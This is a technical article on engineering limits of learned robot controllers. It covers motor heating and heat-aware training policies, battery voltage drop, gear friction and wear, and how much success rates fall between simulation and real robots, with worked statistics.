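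Suppose a motor has a thermal resistance of 2 °C per watt and a time constant of 800 seconds, it starts at the room temperature of 26 °C, and the robot shuts down if the motor reaches 86 °C. If the motor produces 40 W of heat, it would eventually reach 106 °C, so it passes the limit after about 18.5 minutes. At 28 W, it settles at 82 °C and the robot keeps running. Because heat grows with the square of torque, reducing the torque by about 16% is enough to lower the heat from 40 W to 28 W.

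This example simplifies a real leg, in which neighbouring motors also warm each other. It also assumes constant heat output, although the resistance of copper rises by about 0.4% per degree. At the same torque, a motor at 86 °C produces 24% more heat than one at 25 °C. If the motor produced 28 W of heat at 25 °C and the torque stayed constant, its temperature would rise towards 98 °C instead of 82 °C, and it would shut down after about half an hour.

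A robot usually has to stop when any one motor reaches its limit, even if the others are cool. Two motors like the one above that each produce 25 W of heat would both settle at 76 °C. If one produced 40 W and the other 10 W, the total would be the same, but the first would overheat. Training a policy to save energy therefore does not guarantee that it will keep every motor cool.

Overheating has long interrupted work with large robots. In *Thermal Recovery of Multi-Limbed Robots with Electric Actuators*, Jorgensen, Holley and colleagues (2019) report that the operator of Valkyrie, a humanoid at NASA's Johnson Space Center, constantly had to watch the motor temperatures, and that work stopped whenever the torso or legs became too hot. Switching off the motors was impractical because a humanoid needs torque to stay upright, so the team wrote a program that searches for standing poses, on one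 leg or both, in which the hottest motors can cool.

### Why reinforcement learning misses heat

If a simulator does not model temperature, a gait that would overheat a real robot still earns its full reward. Adding temperature to the simulator is not enough, because reinforcement learning usually uses short practice runs called episodes. In a 20-second episode, the motor in the example warms by 2.0 °C at 40 W and by 1.4 °C at 28 W. The difference between the two gaits is only 0.6 °C, although the temperatures the motor would eventually reach differ by 24 °C. The motor's starting temperature can easily matter more than anything the policy does during the episode.

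Longer episodes would not easily solve the problem. A policy that issues 50 commands per second gives about 55,000 of them before the motor in the example shuts down. The learning algorithm would have to identify which of them caused the shutdown, and it normally gives little weight to consequences that far ahead.

Researchers have found two ways to give the policy earlier feedback. One is to penalize how fast a motor is warming, which responds to torque immediately. The other is to penalize the calculated temperature the motor would eventually reach if the robot kept up its current gait.

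### A walking robot limited by its battery instead of its motors

In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) penalized the predicted final temperature. They used the Unitree Go2, a 16 kg four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. It shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's controller and no load, it overheated after walking for about two hours at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room, while the battery still had charge.

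The team first built a thermal model with 13 parts, or nodes: the twelve motors and the robot's body. If $T$ is the list of 13 temperatures, the model has the form

$$\mathbf C\,\dot T = Q - \mathbf G\,(T - T_a) - \mathbf L\,T$$

$\mathbf C$ contains the heat capacities, $Q$ the heat produced at each node, $\mathbf G$ the losses to the air and $\mathbf L$ the flow of heat between nodes. The heat comes from the windings, friction and the electronics, and the motors cool faster when the robot moves faster. In the fitted model, the strongest link between nodes is between the calf and thigh motors, which sit side by side. This link, which a model of each motor in isolation would leave out, carries almost twice as much heat per degree of temperature difference as the path from either motor to still air.

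To find the model's 22 parameters, the team recorded two runs of more than four hours each. One robot walked at different speeds, stood in different stances, carried a 5 kg load that the team shifted off centre, and rested. Temperatures alone cannot determine all the parameters, because doubling every heat source, heat capacity and thermal conductance would leave the temperatures unchanged, so the team also measured the power drawn from the battery. The robot used 44 W at rest, but a fit to temperatures alone gave 18 W.

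The fitted model predicted motor temperatures with an average error below 1 °C on 21 further runs, which included a second Go2, different controllers, loads of up to 10 kg and speeds of up to 1.4 metres per second. The team had used nine of these runs to choose the model's structure. On the other twelve, which are a stricter test, the average error was 0.97 °C.

Under a steady gait, the temperatures eventually stop changing. Setting the left side of the equation to zero leaves 13 linear equations for the 13 final temperatures, which a computer solves in microseconds. During training, the software did this at every step, using torques and joint speeds averaged over about one second. It then rescaled each motor's predicted temperature to a number $x_i$, which is 0 at 40 °C or below and 1 at 80 °C, and penalized

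$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\Big)^{1/20}$$

Because of the high power, the hottest motors dominate the penalty. If one motor is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven stay below 40 °C, the penalty is 0.88, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary average. The policy receives no temperature readings. It learned to walk upright on straighter legs, which lowers the torque at the calf joints. The baseline policy, trained without the heat penalty, walked in a crouch.

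The team then ran both policies on the real robot, first with a 5 kg load on a flat floor and then without a load on a factory circuit with steep stairs and a ramp. The energy figures below are calculated from the reported power on the flat floor and the energy per lap on the circuit.

| Test | Policy | Room | Time | Distance | Energy used | Reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floor, 5 kg | Baseline | 22 °C | 19 min | 1.1 km | about 77 Wh | Overheating |
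| Flat floor, 5 kg | Heat-aware | 26 °C | 174 min | 10.0 km | about 412 Wh | Empty battery |
| Factory circuit | Baseline | 23 °C | 111 min | 6.2 km | about 335 Wh | Overheating |
| Factory circuit | Heat-aware | 25 °C | 193 min | 11.2 km | about 414 Wh | Empty battery |

The baseline was tested in a cooler room both times, which put the heat-aware policy at a disadvantage. With that policy, the robot's hottest motor still stayed 14 °C below the limit on the flat floor and 22 °C below it on the circuit.

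The heat-aware policy also used less energy, drawing 142 W on the flat floor compared with 244 W for the baseline. At 244 W, a full battery would last about 101 minutes, so the baseline could not have lasted 174 minutes even with perfect cooling. On the circuit, the baseline completed 25 laps and had enough energy for about 31, while the heat-aware policy completed 47. Most of that gain came from using less energy per lap, since removing the heat limit alone would have added only about six laps.

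The ninefold gain on the flat floor also depends on how hot the baseline ran. In simulations with a 5 kg load and a 30 °C room, its hottest motor was on course to reach 131 °C on average. Adding a penalty on squared torque to the baseline lowered this to 80 °C, and the heat-aware policy reached 72 °C. Most of the reduction was therefore possible without a thermal model, but 80 °C leaves little margin for a hot day or a heavier load. The hardware tests did not include the baseline with the torque penalty, so its endurance on the real robot is unknown.

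The simulation predicted the heat from the new gait fairly well. Final temperatures calculated from the real robot's torques were higher than the simulated ones by 0.8 °C without a load and 4.6 °C with a 5 kg load. On simulated stairs, the heat-aware policy followed speed commands slightly less accurately, by 0.02 to 0.03 metres per second at a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. This difference matters little for a patrol robot, but the tests did not include sprints or jumps, where always saving torque might reduce performance more.

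### The cost of caution

Small motors can overheat in under a minute. *Olaf* (Müller, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a walking robot of Disney's snowman, with a heavy head on a slim neck and small motors under a costume. The team had the robot look upward and slowly turn its head. When the robot had been trained without a heat term in the reward, the motor that tilts the neck reached 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to avoid damaging the motor.

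Unlike the Go2's policy, Olaf's policy reads the motor temperatures, and its reward limits how fast they may rise:

$$\dot T \le \gamma\,(T_{\max} - T)$$

Olaf's neck motors had a limit $T_{\max}$ of 80 °C. The team set $\gamma$ to 0.312 per second, so a motor at 70 °C could warm by up to 3.1 °C per second without penalty, while any warming at 80 °C was penalised. With this term, the robot performed the same movement for an hour, and the neck motor averaged 77.3 °C over the final minute. As the motor approached the limit, the policy moved the head towards a more horizontal position, which needs less torque to hold. The joints were then an average of 8 degrees off their target angles.

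The thermal model behind this reward was much simpler than the Go2's. It treated each neck motor separately and ignored friction, but after fitting it to 20 minutes of recordings, the team predicted temperatures over a new ten-minute run with an average error of 1.9 °C. The fitted cooling rate implies a time constant of about 26 seconds, so a training episode can cover much of the warming. The fitted air temperature was 44 °C, probably because the costume traps heat.

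In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) at Huazhong University of Science and Technology used the same kind of reward on a Unitree A1, another four-legged robot. The robot carried 3 kg at 1 metre per second. Under the baseline policy, a front knee motor overheated after about 7 minutes. Under the heat-aware policy, the robot walked for more than 26 minutes, until the battery was empty. The team could not match the starting temperatures outdoors, so the ratio between the two times is approximate.

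The A1's motors take much longer to heat up than a training episode lasts, so Qian and colleagues started many simulated robots with motors already near the 60 °C limit. The policy learned to keep the motors from overheating, but it held the same cautious posture even when they were cool. The team reports that this posture limits the robot's mobility and makes steep slopes and stairs harder.

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme version of this problem in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*. When they trained a single policy to handle both heat and difficult terrain, the simulated robot ended up standing still. They therefore trained an ordinary walking policy first, kept it fixed, and trained a second policy to add corrections. These corrections stay small while the motors are cool and grow as the motors warm up.

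The team compared three policies on a 650-metre outdoor route with slopes, grass, cobblestones and stairs, again with a 3 kg load. Under the ordinary policy, a motor overheated in about 5 minutes, before the halfway point. The robot lost its balance going down the stairs under a single heat-aware policy, which the team had fine-tuned on nearly flat ground to keep the robot walking. With the two-part policy, the robot finished in about 13 minutes, and its hottest motor stayed below 50 °C.

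Robots had more trouble finishing the route when their motors started hot. In simulations that began with the motors at 58 °C, the motors overheated in fewer than 10% of runs with the two-part policy, compared with about 70% with the ordinary one. However, robots using the two-part policy drifted off the planned path in about 70% of runs on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. A robot that turns away from a staircase cools its motors but fails to deliver a parcel to the top. For jobs like this, a planner would have to choose a slower speed, an easier route or a pause before the motors became hot.

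Developers had left heat out of the simulators, although these studies show that the equations are simple and add little computing time. The equations do require values measured on each type of robot. Measuring them required 20 minutes of data for Olaf's neck and more than eight hours for the Go2, while both A1 studies used earlier measurements by members of the same university group. The Go2 model also worked on a second robot of the same type, which suggests that a manufacturer could measure one robot and supply the results to everyone who trains policies for that type.

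### Cooling hardware

Training can reduce the heat that a task produces, but a robot still needs torque to support its weight and its load. Once training has reduced the heat as far as it can, further improvement requires hardware that cools the motor better, and sustainable torque rises by less than cooling does. The motor in the first example can run indefinitely while producing 30 W of heat. Halving its thermal resistance would raise that limit to 60 W, but heat grows with the square of torque, so the motor could sustain only 41% more torque. On a 40 °C day, the original motor could shed only 23 W, so its sustainable torque would fall by about 12%.

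Several teams in the April 2026 half-marathon for humanoids in Beijing used liquid cooling. The winning robot, Lightning, from the phone maker Honor, circulates more than four litres of coolant a minute, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record*. Water at that flow rate carries away about 280 W for each degree it warms, while a Go2 calf or thigh motor in still air loses 0.18 W per degree. The heat must pass from the windings into the liquid and then into the outside air, so the flow rate alone does not determine how much torque the robot can sustain.

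People's Daily's *China-developed humanoid robot breaks half-marathon record in Beijing* (2026) reports that teams lowered joint temperatures from 70–80 °C to around 60 °C by combining liquid and air cooling. The article does not give the speeds or loads behind these temperatures, so they only roughly indicate the benefit. Yanran Ding, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that motors were already good enough for short runs, but that over longer distances "the cooling is the bottleneck".

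Robots have used liquid cooling since at least 2013. IEEE Spectrum's *This Robot Can Do More Pushups Because It Sweats* partly credits it for the SCHAFT humanoid's success at that year's DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials, a contest for disaster-response robots. The article also describes a University of Tokyo robot that cooled itself by letting water seep out of its frame. Pumps, radiators and fans add weight and take up space, and Ségas and colleagues also point to their cost and power consumption. The extra weight raises the torque a robot needs to stand and walk, which offsets some of the benefit of cooling.

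### Battery charge and voltage

Once its motors stayed cool, the Go2 ran until its battery was empty, using a little over 410 watt-hours. Better training can extend the runtime only so far, because the electronics and idle motors use 44 W even when the robot is resting, almost a third of the 142 W it used while walking with its load. If a new policy halved the other 98 W, the robot would walk for about 4.4 hours instead of 2.9. Even if walking took no extra power, the battery would last about 9.4 hours.

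A battery also loses voltage under load, because its internal resistance uses up part of the voltage:

$$V = V_0 - I R_b$$

$V_0$ is the battery's voltage without a load, $I$ is the current and $R_b$ is the internal resistance. $V_0$ falls as the battery discharges, and $R_b$ usually rises with age and in the cold.

In a hypothetical 30-volt battery with an internal resistance of 0.1 ohms, a steady walk that draws 5 amperes lowers the voltage by half a volt, or less than 2%. A jump that draws 60 amperes lowers it by 6 volts, or a fifth. The top speed of an electric motor is roughly proportional to its supply voltage, because the spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply. In this example, the top speed at which the legs can extend would fall by about a fifth just when the jump needs the most speed. Voltage drop is therefore likely to spoil jumps and sprints long before it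 affects a slow walk.

The formula is easy to add to a simulator, but realistic values for a worn battery are harder to obtain. Ségas and colleagues recorded the Go2's voltage and current but used them to calculate power, so their results show how long a charge lasts but not how much torque or speed the robot loses as the battery runs down. They also published 48 hours of recordings with a voltage reading every two seconds. These would help to measure the slow decline in voltage over a charge, but the readings are too far apart to capture the drop during a single push of a leg.

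Most of these problems shrink if a fresh battery is always available. People's Daily reports that crews at the half-marathon changed batteries in less than ten seconds without restarting the robot, which previously took several minutes. This works well beside a race track, but a robot that works alone needs a charging station or a machine that can swap its battery, and it loses working time on every trip there.

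### Gear friction and wear

The gears between a motor and its joint make the link between current and torque less exact. On Valkyrie's knee, Jorgensen and colleagues found that the same current could produce different torques, depending on the direction of movement and whether the load was rising or falling. The joint's springs also shifted the relationship between current and torque to one side. A simulator that converts current into torque with a single constant misses both effects. These effects mattered less for predicting heat, since an earlier thermal model that ignored them also gave reasonable results.

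Gear grease is thicker when cold, so a joint generally resists movement more at the start of a shift than after an hour of work. A policy that works well on a warm robot may move its joints too little on a cold morning, although feedback from the joint sensors can correct part of the error.

The heat studies give only indirect evidence of the size of this effect. The Go2 model assumes that friction stays the same at all temperatures. Its fitted value equals a constant drag of about 0.24 newton-metres at the hip and thigh joints, which produces roughly 0.7 W of heat at 3 radians per second. Leaving out frictional heat made the model noticeably less accurate, so a large change in friction during warm-up would probably have caused noticeable prediction errors. Smaller changes could have gone unnoticed and still affected how precisely a leg moves. Measuring them would require moving the same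 joint at several controlled temperatures and recording the torque.

Wear can change a motor more than warming up does. In *Estimation and Control of Motor Core Temperature with Online Learning*, Kawaharazuka, Hiraoka and colleagues (2020) studied a University of Tokyo humanoid whose motors pull on wires that act as tendons. They compared a new motor with one that had been used for more than half a year and no longer turned well. After both had pulled with a force of 200 newtons for 90 seconds, their housing temperatures differed by about 15 °C.

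The datasheet values for the larger of this robot's two motor types imply that the housing would warm by about 30 °C under the same load. If the tested motors were of that type, the difference between the old and new motors was half the expected warming. One pair of motors cannot show how fast motors normally wear, especially when the older one was already running poorly. But the result does show that a thermal model fitted to a new robot can become badly wrong for an old one, which might then overheat at a load that is safe according to the model.

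Kawaharazuka and colleagues dealt with this by using software that repeatedly predicts how the temperature of each motor's housing will change over 30 seconds, compares the prediction with the sensor readings, and adjusts five parameters to reduce the error. One of them is the temperature of the surroundings, which can rise inside a crowded robot body. If the other four drift too far from their earlier values, the software reports a possible fault. This reduces the need for repeated laboratory tests, but it tracks only wear that affects heating. A loose screw or a worn gear tooth may make movement less precise long before it changes a motor's temperature.

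Gentler movement might slow wear. Müller and colleagues trained Olaf to put its feet down more softly, which reduced the average noise by 13.5 decibels, and they expect this to make the robot last longer. They did not test this, which would take far longer than recording the noise. The developer Yobotics told People's Daily that its robot ran a half-marathon every day from March 2026 to prepare for the race. The company added liquid cooling and reinforced key materials to deal with overheating and mechanical fatigue.

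Tests like these are slow because recording six months of ordinary wear takes six months. Engineers can shorten the wait by using heavier loads or more robots, but heavier loads may cause different kinds of damage. The manufacturer may also have replaced the part by the time the results are in.

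## The same policy tested in simulation and on a real robot

Researchers run the same policy in simulation and on a real robot, and count the successes in each, to measure how much the combined effect of all the differences between the two lowers the robot's success rate.

### Matching the weights and the starting positions

In the strictest version of this test, the policy has identical weights (the numbers in its neural network) in simulation and on the robot. Each real trial starts from the same arrangement of objects as a simulated one, and the same rule decides what counts as a success. Over $n$ pairs of trials, the performance gap is

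$$G = \frac{n_{\text{sim}} - n_{\text{real}}}{n}$$

where $n_{\text{sim}}$ is the number of pairs in which the policy succeeded only in simulation and $n_{\text{real}}$ the number in which it succeeded only on the real robot. Pairs with the same outcome cancel out. An arrangement that is awkward in both worlds therefore does not count against the real robot.

Many comparisons are looser than this. *Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 90% to 97.5% in simulation and 80% on a real arm for a method in which an AI model writes the goals for a motion planner. In simulation, a task counted as solved if any of several revised sets of goals solved it, and the real trials included deliberate disturbances of the scene, so the difference between the percentages does not measure a gap in performance between simulation and the real arm.

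Using different weights in simulation and on the real robot can even reverse the result. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) trained one neural network on demonstrations recorded with a real arm and another of the same design on simulated demonstrations, then tested the first on a real arm and the second in simulation. The real arm succeeded in 61% of 906 episodes and the simulated arm in 45% of the matching ones, but the first network was trained on about twice as many demonstrations. When Hickok ran identical weights in both settings, every policy did better in simulation.

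### Pegs, gears and nuts

The largest losses recorded here come from assembly. *CoRMA* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested policies that push a bolt into a hole, mesh a gear and screw a nut onto a thread. The robot had no camera. Instead, software gave the policy the target's position with an error of about 3 mm, to imitate camera error, and the policy had to do the rest using force and joint readings.

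The baseline was FORGE, an existing method that trains assembly policies in simulation by reinforcement learning. The team's method, CoRMA, adds a network that estimates the part's type of contact, such as first touch, sliding or jamming, from recent forces, movements and commands.

| Task | Policy | Simulation | Real robot | 95% confidence interval, real | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
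| Peg insertion | FORGE | 79/80 (99%) | 3/24 (13%) | 4–31% | 86 |
| Peg insertion | CoRMA | 48/80 (60%) | 11/22 (50%) | 31–69% | 10 |
| Gear meshing | FORGE | 80/80 (100%) | 5/20 (25%) | 11–47% | 75 |
| Gear meshing | CoRMA | 74/80 (93%) | 13/20 (65%) | 43–82% | 28 |
| Nut threading | FORGE | 54/80 (68%) | 0/20 (0%) | 0–16% | 68 |
| Nut threading | CoRMA | 73/80 (91%) | 16/27 (59%) | 41–76% | 32 |

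FORGE scored higher than the other policy in simulation on both the pegs and the gears, but it did worse on both with this robot. The simulated scores therefore did not predict the real success rate or which policy was better.

The size of FORGE's losses should be read with some caution. Its developers designed it around a Franka arm, while Wang and colleagues used a Marvin arm with its own control software, which converts each commanded hand position into joint angles. They list several errors this conversion can introduce, including failed conversions, joints that reach their limits, late motor commands and flexing of the arm. CoRMA's commands passed through the same software, so these errors do not by themselves explain why FORGE did worse, but FORGE's policies may have been more sensitive to them. Wang and colleagues also developed CoRMA, and developers usually know best how to get their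 own method working. They do not describe matching the starting positions trial by trial.

The nut-threading result is the hardest to interpret. The policy succeeded in two thirds of simulated trials but in none of 20 real ones. Difficult physics may explain the difference, but a single wrong setting could also produce it. On the real robot, a probing movement after each attempt checks whether the part is in place, and Wang and colleagues warn that a mismatch in this check may have affected threading more than the other tasks.

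### How much a few dozen trials can show

FORGE's 3 successes in 24 attempts at peg insertion give an observed rate of 12.5%. Another 24 attempts would probably have given a slightly different number, and a confidence interval expresses how far the true rate may plausibly lie from the observed one. The intervals in the table, which statisticians call Wilson intervals, contain every true rate $p$ that satisfies

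$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials. The square root is the typical size of the chance error in a series of $n$ trials. For $p = 0.31$ and 24 trials, the right-hand side is 0.185, which is also the distance from 0.31 to 0.125, so 31% is the upper end of the interval. The lower end is at 4%. If researchers repeated the whole series many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

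A few trials are enough to establish a large gap. The same formula gives an interval of 93% to 99.8% for FORGE's 79 successes in 80 simulated trials. Even if the true rates were 93% in simulation and 31% on the real robot, the gap would be 62 percentage points. CoRMA's gap of 10 points on the same task is much less certain, because its real success rate could lie anywhere between 31% and 69%. These intervals cover only chance variation on one arm with one set of parts, so the success rate of a second Marvin arm with more worn gears could fall outside them.

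High reliability takes far more trials to demonstrate. A policy that fails 1% of the time gets through $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $0.99^n$. To show with 95% confidence that a policy is at least 99% reliable, a flawless series has to be so long that this probability drops below 5%:

$$0.99^n < 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

That means 299 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, engineers need 473 trials in total, and a target of 99.9% requires 2,995 trials without a failure. In Hickok's tests, the median trial with one of the policies lasted 38 seconds. If putting the objects back took another minute, 299 trials would take about eight hours for one task, and engineers would have to start again after every change to the policy. More computing power helps only if engineers can trust simulated trials to replace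 some of the real ones.

### A cheap arm and its digital twin

Hickok's second experiment comes closest to the strict design. It used the SO-101, a 3D-printed arm whose parts cost about $120 to $150. Hickok used Isaac Lab to build a digital twin of the arm, a simulation that matches one particular robot and its surroundings. Hickok tested five policies, four of which were neural networks fine-tuned only on simulated demonstrations. The fifth used a language model to write control programs and one of those four networks, Galaxea 0.5, to do the grasping.

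Each policy attempted the same 45 arrangements of household objects in simulation and on the real robot. The tasks were to put one or four objects into a bin, place an object next to another or between two others, and move an object in a given direction. Hickok reproduced the arrangements on the real table by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view. The room did not appear in the training data.

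| Policy | Simulation | Real robot | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 38/45 (84%) | 29/45 (64%) | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30/45 (67%) | 24/45 (53%) | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25/45 (56%) | 11/45 (24%) | 31 |
| π0.5 | 22/45 (49%) | 8/45 (18%) | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11/45 (24%) | 7/45 (16%) | 9 |

Simulation overstated every policy's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Of the 225 pairs of trials, 57 succeeded only in simulation and 10 only on the real arm. If success were equally likely in both settings, those 67 pairs would have split roughly evenly, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

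The five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and on the real robot. Five policies have 120 possible orders, so a simulator whose scores were unrelated to real performance would match the real order less than 1% of the time. Some places in the real order are uncertain, however. π0.5 beat MolmoAct2 by only one trial. The language model's policy solved ten real arrangements that Galaxea 0.5 failed and failed five that Galaxea solved, but chance could easily produce that difference.

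Some of the successes lost on the real robot had ordinary causes. The real bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and an attempt failed if the bin moved more than half an inch. Hickok considers this the main reason for the low real scores on the bin tasks. GR00T N1.7 put the single object into the bin in all nine simulated trials but only three of the nine real ones. This difference accounts for 6 of the 14 successes it lost on the real robot. The policy with the language model knocked the bin in 5 of its 16 real failures. If those five attempts had succeeded, the gap between its simulated and real scores would have shrunk from 20 points to 9.

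Many of the larger objects were also 10% to 30% smaller in simulation than in reality, which made them easier to fit between the fingers and place in tight spaces. The simulated trials used the scene's standard appearance, which the policies had seen in training, but the real room was new to them. The simulator scored its trials automatically, and Hickok judged the real ones by the same rules.

Simple measurements with a scale and a ruler would have revealed the wrong bin and the wrong sizes. These errors widened the gap, but they are not evidence of a lasting limit on simulation. Hickok advises treating simulated success rates as an upper bound on real ones. That holds for these five policies, but a simulator can also underestimate a robot's success rate. If the simulated bin had been the lighter one, some of the errors would have lowered the simulated success rates instead of raising them.

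### When simulated rankings disagree with real ones

SIMPLER is a widely cited simulator for testing policies trained on real data, and its developers showed that it could rank them much as real tests did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested it again, along with two other simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The policies were five vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. They attempted nine tabletop tasks while the researchers changed the lighting or image quality, the layout, the wording of the instructions or the objects. The researchers compared all three simulators with the same 1,115 real trials, five for each combination of policy, task and type of change.

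The measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. For five policies, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality. A value of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking costs 0.1.

| Simulator | Vision | Layout | Wording | New objects | Average |
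|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

SIMPLER's results agreed only weakly with those from the real robot. When the wording changed, for example, the policy π0-FAST ranked third in reality but last in SIMPLER. VLA-Arena exactly reproduced the real ranking of policies when the wording changed, but its ranking under visual changes was unrelated to the real one. A simulator that ranks policies correctly under one kind of change could therefore mislead an engineer about another.

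With only five policies, these correlations are rough. In any one column, a random ranking would reach 0.4 or more about a quarter of the time, and 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The evidence that REALM is better than SIMPLER is therefore suggestive at best, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a definitive ranking of simulators. For tasks they had to build from scratch, they also fine-tuned the policies on simulated demonstrations, so the weights may not always have been identical in simulation and on the real robot.

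The researchers ruled out one explanation for the poor agreement, that the simulated objects differed from one program to the next. For the task on which the simulators agreed least, putting a banana into a box, they replaced the banana in REALM with corn, a courgette, a hotdog, a carrot and a cucumber in turn. The success rates changed, but the ranking of the policies did not. The researchers conclude that the overall realism of the simulator matters more than small differences between objects. The experiment did not separate the effects of rendering, control and contact physics, which are all part of that realism.

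Hickok's perfect ranking and SIMPLER's weak one are compatible. Hickok tuned the twin to a single table and trained the policies in it, and the policies' real success rates ranged widely, from 16% to 64%. How well a simulator ranks one set of policies on one robot is a poor predictor of how well it will do on another robot.

### Robots that did as well in reality

Shentu, Baldassini and colleagues (2026), in *Do Rigid-Body Simulators Dream of Soft Robots?*, found no loss in performance from simulation to the real robot. Their robot is a flexible, trunk-like arm bent by nine tendons and mounted on the end of an ordinary robot arm. In one task, it wraps itself around a cylinder, lifts it and drops it into a bin. In the other, it reaches behind a wall and flips a light switch with a contact area of about 7 by 10 mm. The policies learned from 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded in simulation.

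In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 trials on each task. In reality, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts at grasping (76%) and 18 of 23 at the switch (78%). This close match is surprising because soft bodies are usually hard to simulate. But the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 55% to 89% for grasping and from 58% to 90% for the switch. The data rule out a drop as large as FORGE's, but not a drop of 15 percentage points between simulation and reality.

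The team had removed several common sources of error. An optical tracker reported the target's position, so camera images could not introduce errors. They fitted the simulated arm's stiffness and tendon properties to measurements of the real arm, and adjusted the objects' weight and friction by hand. They did not randomize the physical settings during training.

After the fit, the simulated tip was still an average of 7.7 mm away from the real one, about the width of the switch. The robot could flip the switch anyway because it braced against the surrounding panel before pressing down. A soft body also bends if it touches something slightly earlier or later than expected, whereas a stiff arm pushing a bolt against the rim of a hole builds up a large force over a very small distance.

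Policies that rely on cameras can also transfer to real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) describes a policy trained on large-scale simulated data without any real demonstrations, and Hickok reports that it scored 79.2% on real pick-and-place tasks. The result shows that the policy works on a real robot, but Hickok cites no matching simulated score, so the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown. The result is consistent with the Genie Sim comparison, where simulated and real scores agreed closely.

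The large gaps therefore occur mainly in assembly, where stiff parts have to fit together with little clearance. Gaps are generally smaller in picking and placing, at least when the simulated objects have the right size and weight. The light switch task required precision but did not have a large gap. The size of the gap seems to depend on whether the robot's body or its policy can compensate for a small error. On peg insertion, with the same arm and the same bolt, one policy lost 86 points and the other lost 10.

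### Slipping boxes and the search for a cause

In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot in simulation to rotate a large cardboard box about each of its three axes and to pass a bar from one side to the other. They then ran 40 trials of each task on the real robot, with starting positions from the same range as in simulation. In all four tasks, the most common failure was the object slipping unexpectedly, which may mean that the simulator got friction wrong.

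In the forward box-flipping task, the policy's success rate fell from 93% in simulation to 82% in reality. A comparison policy, trained on copies of one demonstration shifted to new positions, went from 38% to 35%. The first policy's drop is about 4 trials in 40, which could be chance.

Dai and colleagues blame friction and the softness of the cardboard. The real box deforms under the hands and its edges become rounded, while the simulated box is rigid. In their view, this lowers the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back. During training, they varied the box's friction coefficient between 0.8 and 1.2, so if the real value was below 0.8, the policies were never trained on it. The flip takes less than half a second, which leaves the controller little time to correct a slip.

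The explanation is plausible, but the team did not measure the friction of the real box or test the policies on a different surface. Errors in vision or calibration can also make an object slip. A hand pressing on a surface keeps its grip only if the tangent of the angle between its push and the perpendicular is smaller than the friction coefficient. At a coefficient of 0.8, a push at 30 degrees holds. The hand slips if the coefficient drops to 0.5, or if the coefficient stays at 0.8 but a misjudged box position changes the angle to 40 degrees, and the two failures would look much the same on video.

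Wang and colleagues used no camera, so misread images cannot have caused FORGE's losses in assembly. Shentu and colleagues also used no camera, but they fitted their simulator to the hardware and saw no clear loss. These results suggest that contact, force sensing and motor control cause much of the trouble in assembly. They do not isolate friction as the cause, because the two studies also differed in robot, task and training method. Wang and colleagues name friction, the give of the parts, sensing, delays and controller timing as likely sources. They had not yet used recordings from the real robot to adjust the simulator.

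Testing five suspected causes of failure separately on a real robot would take many trials. Suppose correcting one of them raises real success from 40% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 95 trials with the correction and 95 without it. Testing five corrections one at a time against the same unchanged version would take about 570 trials for a single task. Wang and colleagues ran 133 real trials in total, for two methods and three tasks. Even 570 trials would not reveal combined effects, such as low friction causing failures only when the motors also respond late.

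Researchers could instead change the simulator, where trials are easier to run, and lower the friction until the simulated robot failed as often as the real one. But a matching failure rate would not prove that friction was the cause, because a wrong friction value can compensate for other errors, as it did in the cube-toss simulations. Measuring the real surface separately, such as with a tilt test on the cardboard, would show whether the fitted value was right.

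## Experiments on methods for closing the gap

Correcting one suspected error and testing the robot again is a more direct way to find the cause of a failure. Researchers often do this with an ablation, in which they train a policy with and without one component of their method, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. Aljalbout and colleagues divide methods for closing the gap into those that make the simulator more accurate and those that help the policy cope with the errors that remain.

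### Fitting the simulator to measurements

In its simplest form, system identification is a search for the simulator parameters $\xi$ that give the smallest replay error, the squared distance between the real and simulated paths under the same commands:

$$\sum_t \big\| s_t^{\text{real}} - s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi) \big\|^2$$

where $s_t^{\text{real}}$ is the recorded state at time $t$ and $s_t^{\text{sim}}(\xi)$ the simulated one. The parameters can include delays and control rates as well as masses and friction coefficients.

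A single corrected value can remove much of the error, as the motors' effective inertia did in the simulations of parcel-grabbing arms.

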